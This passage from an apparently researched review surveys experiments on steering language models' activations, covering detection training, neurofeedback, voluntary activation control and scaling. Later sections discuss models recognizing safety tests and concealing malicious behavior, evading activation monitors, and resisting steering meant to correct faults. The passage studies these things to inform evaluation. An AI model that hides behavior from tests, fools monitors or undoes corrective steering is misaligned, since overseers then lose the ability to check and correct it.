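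The training damaged other abilities too. Gemma's score on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, fell from 82.8% to 13.0%, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 73.9% to 51.1%. Gemma was damaged the most, and its susceptibility also rose the most. Rivera and Africa link that rise to Gemma's strong detection, but the table doesn't support this. Qwen 2.5 32B detected more injections than Gemma, yet its susceptibility rose about half as much. Qwen 2.5 7B detected 85.5%, and its susceptibility barely changed. Damage is the more plausible explanation, though five models are too few to establish it.

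The scoring also accounts for part of the effect. A trial counts as successful steering only if the model gives the particular wrong answer, so garbled text counts as resisting the steering. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's answers were incoherent, whereas the trained models stayed fluent. As an invented example, suppose that in 100 trials the original model gives the steered answer 20 times, another coherent answer 25 times and nonsense 55 times, while the trained model gives the steered answer 40 times and another coherent answer 60 times. The steering success rate doubles from 20% to 40%, but among coherent answers it falls from 20/45 = 44% to 40%, so the trained model is slightly harder to mislead. Incoherence is less of a problem at lower strengths. Separate figures for correct, steered and garbled answers would show how much of the increase remains when garbled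 answers are excluded.

Rivera and Africa also propose that detection and ordinary answering use different pathways, so the signal that produces a report never acts on the disturbance. This fits the rotation they found. In Gemma, the signal for a report rises above its normal level only from about layer 34 of 42, which leaves few layers to counteract the disturbance before the model produces a token. It also fits the gate features in Gemma3-27B, which mostly make a denial more or less likely. But nobody has shown that the pathways are separate. One test would be to block the detection signal during a factual question and check that the answer stays the same.

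The models may not have noticed the steering during these tests. Neither the factual questions nor the harmful requests mentioned injections, and the trained behavior may depend on being asked about them. The compliance vector also came from contrasts between complying and refusing, not from single concepts, so the detector may not have recognized it.

The most informative control would be a model that gets the same amount of training without learning to detect anything. If it became just as easy to steer, learning to detect injections would not explain the change. An easier test could reduce the adapter's strength. At 90% strength, Gemma still detected every injection, and its GSM8K score recovered from 13% to 33%. If it also became harder to steer at that setting, damage from the training would be the likely reason it was easier to steer at full strength.

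These experiments show that a model can learn to report steering very reliably without gaining any visible protection from it, but they don't show that noticing a disturbance makes a model more vulnerable. Conversely, Yu and colleagues trained models to keep refusing after the refusal direction was removed, without teaching them to notice the removal.

### Doubt works if someone else supplies it

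Theron's work on mathematics problems suggests that the bottleneck can also be at the other end. The models made mistakes without being steered, and rated their confidence in each step and in the solution so far. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, found the first wrong step in each failed attempt.

The models' stated confidence seldom fell much when they made an error. It fell by at least 10 percentage points at 8.7% of first errors in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 4.1% of matching correct steps, and at fewer than 2% of errors in the other three models. Theron then cut the solutions off after the wrong step, replaced the stated confidence with either 95% or 10%, and let the models continue. The two tags have the same format, so comparing their results separates the effect of doubt from that of the interruption. In another version, Theron instructed the models to re-examine their work if their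 confidence in the solution fell below 50%.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own confidence in its first wrong step | 95.3% | 97.6% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| **After a wrong step: reaches the right answer** | | | | |
| Tag says 95% | 21.2% | 10.6% | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| Tag says 10% | 27.5% | 20.8% | 8.4% | 24.5% |
| Tag says 10%, with the instruction | 38.0% | 32.5% | 9.4% | 38.5% |
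| **After a correct step: reaches the right answer** | | | | |
| Tag says 95% | 92.6% | 81.8% | 69.7% | 93.8% |
| Tag says 10% | 89.1% | 68.8% | 62.1% | 75.7% |

Phi-4 is the clearest case. It expressed 99.9% confidence in its first wrong steps and almost never recovered on its own, but a tag giving 10% confidence raised its success rate to 24.5% without indicating what was wrong. In Nelson and Narens's terms, it had some control and almost no monitoring. But its results come from only 25 problems, because it solved most of the others too reliably for them to be useful in the test. All the models failed most of the time even with the low-confidence tag and the instruction, so their ability to repair errors was also limited.

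The last two rows show why monitoring matters: doubt helps only if it usually arrives in the right place. Theron calculates how often an alarm must be right for the benefits to outweigh the harm:

minimum precision = loss on correct steps / (gain on wrong steps + loss on correct steps)

For Llama without the instruction, this is 13.0 / (10.2 + 13.0) = 56%. For Mistral it is 67%, and for Qwen only 36%. False alarms also accumulate over a solution. If each correct step has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of getting through five correct steps without one is only 77%.

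The models may have registered their errors without expressing them in a percentage. Theron acknowledges this possibility and did not examine the models' token probabilities or activations. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' results give reason to take it seriously, because their Qwen model carried a strong internal signal of an injection and still answered no.

These results and the steering experiments suggest that the form of a signal affects whether a model acts on it. Doubt in the text changes what models do next because they learned from many texts in which people express doubt and then reconsider. They had no such examples for reports of injected thoughts, and in the experiments by Rivera and Africa, these reports appeared only as answers to a separate question. Researchers could next ask a detection-trained model whether it notices an injection, leave its reply in the context, and then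 ask a factual question with the vector still active. Repeating the test with a reply they wrote themselves would show whether accurate detection helps more than a general warning.

### Can a model change its own activations?

If a model noticed a disturbance inside itself, it could reconsider its words, as people do when told they are wrong. It could also respond more directly by changing its activations to offset the disturbance. Several groups have used neurofeedback, a method from neuroscience, to test whether models can change their activations on purpose. In the human version, a person sees a score computed from their brain activity and tries to raise or lower it.

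Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues adapted this to Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025). They chose a direction in the model's activations and showed the model up to 256 sentences about moral and immoral behavior. Each sentence had a label, 0 or 1, based on how far it moved the activations along that direction. The model then had to label new sentences or produce activations that matched a given label. It did both with some success, especially when the direction had a clear meaning such as morality. Control over activations was generally stronger in later layers and larger models. It was also much stronger when the model wrote its own sentence than when the researchers supplied one.

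A model that sees label 1 beside kind acts and label 0 beside cruel ones can work out the pattern and write about a kind act. Its activations will then move in the right direction even if the model has no access to them.

Singh and colleagues tested the labeling half of the experiment with simple classifiers that saw only the embeddings of the input words, before any layer had processed them. For labels derived from the main directions of variation in Llama-3.1-8B's activations, the classifiers did at least as well as the model. When the researchers shuffled the moral labels before choosing the direction, so that it no longer had an obvious meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label. These findings remove the reason for thinking that the original results required the model to have access to its activations. They don't prove that it lacks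 such access, because an arbitrary direction might be hard to use even with it.

The same objection applies to *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, by Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026). They gave models a false claim, such as that the capital of France is New York, and measured how strongly the activations represented the true answer and the false one. After seeing examples, the models could often predict whether that strength was low, medium or high. Singh and colleagues matched or beat the models' accuracy with classifiers that saw only two names from the question, such as "France" and "New York". For the true answer in Gemma-3-27B, the classifier was right 57% of the time and the model 48%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

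### Stricter neurofeedback

In *In-Context Neurofeedback*, Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) had a model repeat the same sentence for 50 turns, so it could not choose its words. After each turn, the model saw a score from 0 to 100 and tried to raise it. It was not told that the score came from a classifier reading its activations. The score rewarded one label, such as positive sentiment, in some sessions, the opposite label in others, and was random in the rest.

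In the sentiment experiments, the classifier's readings drifted upward whatever the score rewarded, so a rising score alone is uninformative. The relevant comparison is between the two opposite rewards, which led to different results in 45 of 120 tests. That is far more than chance would produce, but the differences were always small and inconsistent. Qwen3-8B accounted for 19 of the 45, while the larger Qwen3-32B had only six. Half of the tests measured what the model said about the sentence rather than its activations.

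Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, ran both kinds of experiment on newer models. In the free version, they compared how far a model could move its own score by writing sentences with how far other models could move the same score. Most of the 42 scores came from directions or patterns with no obvious meaning. Over 20 turns, Gemma-4-31B moved its own scores by 24 points and Qwen3.5-27B moved its own by 11, on a scale where 100 points span nearly the whole range of ordinary sentences. But both models moved other models' scores by similar amounts, so they gained no detectable advantage when the activations being scored were their own. They moved the scores by learning from feedback which sentences worked.

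In the fixed version, the researchers supplied the same sentence at every turn and told the model either to raise the score or to lower it. They measured control as

control = (real feedback − random feedback, told to raise) − (real feedback − random feedback, told to lower)

Suppose that when the model tries to raise a score, it ends at 52.0 with real feedback and 51.0 with random feedback. When the model tries to lower the score, it ends at 50.2 with real feedback and 51.0 with random feedback. Subtracting the random-feedback score from the real-feedback score gives 1.0 and −0.8, so control is 1.0 − (−0.8) = 1.8 points. Drift unrelated to the instruction cancels out.

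Three of ten models showed an effect after 30 turns. Control reached 1.8 points in Qwen3.5-27B and 1.1 points in Qwen3.6-27B, but only 0.4 points in Gemma-4-31B. The other seven stayed within 0.2 points of zero. The words were identical, so these three models must have processed them differently depending on the feedback and the goal. The effect is tiny, and Baldelli and colleagues can't fully rule out that random scores affect a model differently when it is trying to raise a number than when it is trying to lower one.

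### Concepts with names

Models have much more control over their internal states when the target is a concept they can name. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Claude models could think about a word such as "aquariums" while copying a sentence, and offering a reward for doing so had much the same effect as a direct instruction.

*Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 2026) extended this to 25 open-weight models. All of them could strengthen a concept such as bread while copying an unrelated sentence, and nearly all could adjust its strength on request across four levels. The models had some control over when they strengthened the concept, most reliably at the end of the sentence, but none could confine the effect to a particular layer. Gemma 3 27B could keep a concept active while factoring polynomials,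 with no loss of accuracy, although the effect became uncertain on the hardest problems.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the paper from Anthropic, offers a possible reason why names help.

 

The Anthropic researchers averaged over a thousand prompts to find, for each word, the direction in the activations that makes a model more likely to say that word now or later. Only a few of these directions are strongly active at any moment, and models can activate them when instructed. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to count to five and "introspect deeply", it wrote only the numbers, but directions for words like "thoughts" and "consciousness" were active in its middle layers. An arbitrary direction has no corresponding word, so an instruction can't refer to it.

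The same research includes a small example of a model apparently noticing a failure without correcting it. When a trained Claude model failed to suppress a thought it was supposed to avoid, the direction for "damn" became active, but the thought remained.

To resist being steered toward bread, a model would have to suppress its representation of bread. The models that Kowalski and colleagues tested could mostly bring a concept down to the level it has when the prompt doesn't mention it, but not clearly below. None of these experiments combined the instruction with an injected vector, so they don't show whether a model could counteract a vector that an experimenter keeps injecting. A direct test would be to tell a model not to think about bread while injecting "bread", and measure how much of the vector remains in later layers.

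### Evaluations that assume steering is invisible

A model that recognizes a safety test may behave better than it would in use, so developers already steer models during tests by suppressing the activations that represent this recognition. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, removing such representations sometimes brought out malicious behavior that the model had concealed. The method would be less useful if the model could tell that someone had altered its activations, since the alteration is itself a strong sign of a test.

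Rivera and Africa conclude that evaluators can't assume steering is invisible. Their results support this as a warning about what training could produce, since a few hours on one GPU were enough to teach models to detect steering. The results are weaker evidence about current models, which had no such training and seldom mention an injection unless someone asks. To undermine an evaluation, a model that detected steering would also have to infer that it was being tested and change its behavior accordingly. The detection-trained models showed no sign of using what they detected in this way.

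The detection failures on principal components suggest that evaluators could avoid detection by building their vectors differently. But those vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the ordinary ones, so they may not have the intended effect on behavior. Checking for detection seems more practical. Evaluators could ask the steered model whether it notices anything, look in its activations for a signal that it doesn't report, and repeat the test with an unrelated vector that disrupts the output equally. If the unrelated vector changes the model's behavior just as much, the change is weak evidence of what the model was concealing.

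Voluntary control raises a similar concern about activation monitors, which some developers use to catch harmful behavior in deployed models. Kowalski and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize when a model was representing a given concept. With false alarms limited to 1%, the classifiers detected the concept in nearly all cases when most models were told to think about it, but in only 5% to 21% of cases when they were told not to. The researchers describe this as evading the monitor, but evasion would mean using a concept while keeping the monitor from detecting it. Copying a sentence about a bus doesn't require any thought of bread, so if a model has stopped representing bread, the monitor is correct not to flag it.

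Baldelli and colleagues came closer to testing this. They had eight models repeat sentences that a monitor flags, such as deceptive answers, and try to change the monitor's score. No model learned to lower it. Qwen3.5-27B could raise it by about a point, which wouldn't help it evade the monitor. Explaining what the monitor detected didn't help. For now, deliberate evasion through feedback looks like a small risk in open models of this size, though larger models might do better.

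### Steering that is meant to help

Steering can also make a deployed model safer, for example by pushing it toward honesty or away from harmful compliance. A model that undid such steering would defeat the safeguard. There is little evidence that models do this on their own. Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved only 3.8% of its steered answers (ESR), and it was responding at least partly to text that had visibly gone wrong. Helpful steering should produce sensible text, which gives the model much less to react to.

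Rivera and Africa suggest that closing the gap between detection and resistance would take explicit training to give correct answers despite a disturbance. Such training would help against attackers who can alter a model's activations, but it might also make the model resist its developers. A model that has learned to keep its behavior stable under any steering would also resist steering meant to correct its faults. Training against particular directions, as with refusal, limits this problem because developers can still steer along the others.

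Training a model only to detect steering looks like a poor defense on current evidence. After this training, the one model tested on harmful requests complied with 23% of them, up from 1%, even without being steered.

### Are larger models harder to steer?

If resistance grew with model size, steering would gradually stop working as a test and as a safeguard. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* found that contrastive vectors had less effect in larger models. The experiments on trained detection allow only one size comparison within a model family, between Qwen 2.5 7B and 32B. Before training, steering produced the intended wrong answer in 24.2% of trials with the 7B model and 21.2% with the 32B model. That difference is small, and incoherent answers could account for it. After training, the larger model had the higher rate, at 34.8% compared with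 28.6%.

Results on voluntary control don't show a consistent trend either. Ji-An and colleagues found more control in larger models, but mostly in a task that rewards good writing. Kowalski and colleagues found no relation to size across 25 models. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest overall score, and within most families newer releases scored lower. In the fixed-sentence experiments by Baldelli and colleagues, the models that showed control had 27 to 31 billion parameters, and smaller relatives of two of them, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, showed none. But Qwen3-32B, an older model about as large as the ones that showed control, also showed none.

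A fair test of whether larger models resist steering more would compare several sizes within one family, scale each steering vector to the typical length of that model's activations, and count incoherent answers separately. Otherwise a larger model may seem to resist because the vector was weaker relative to its activations, or because it became incoherent instead of giving the answer the researchers were steering toward.
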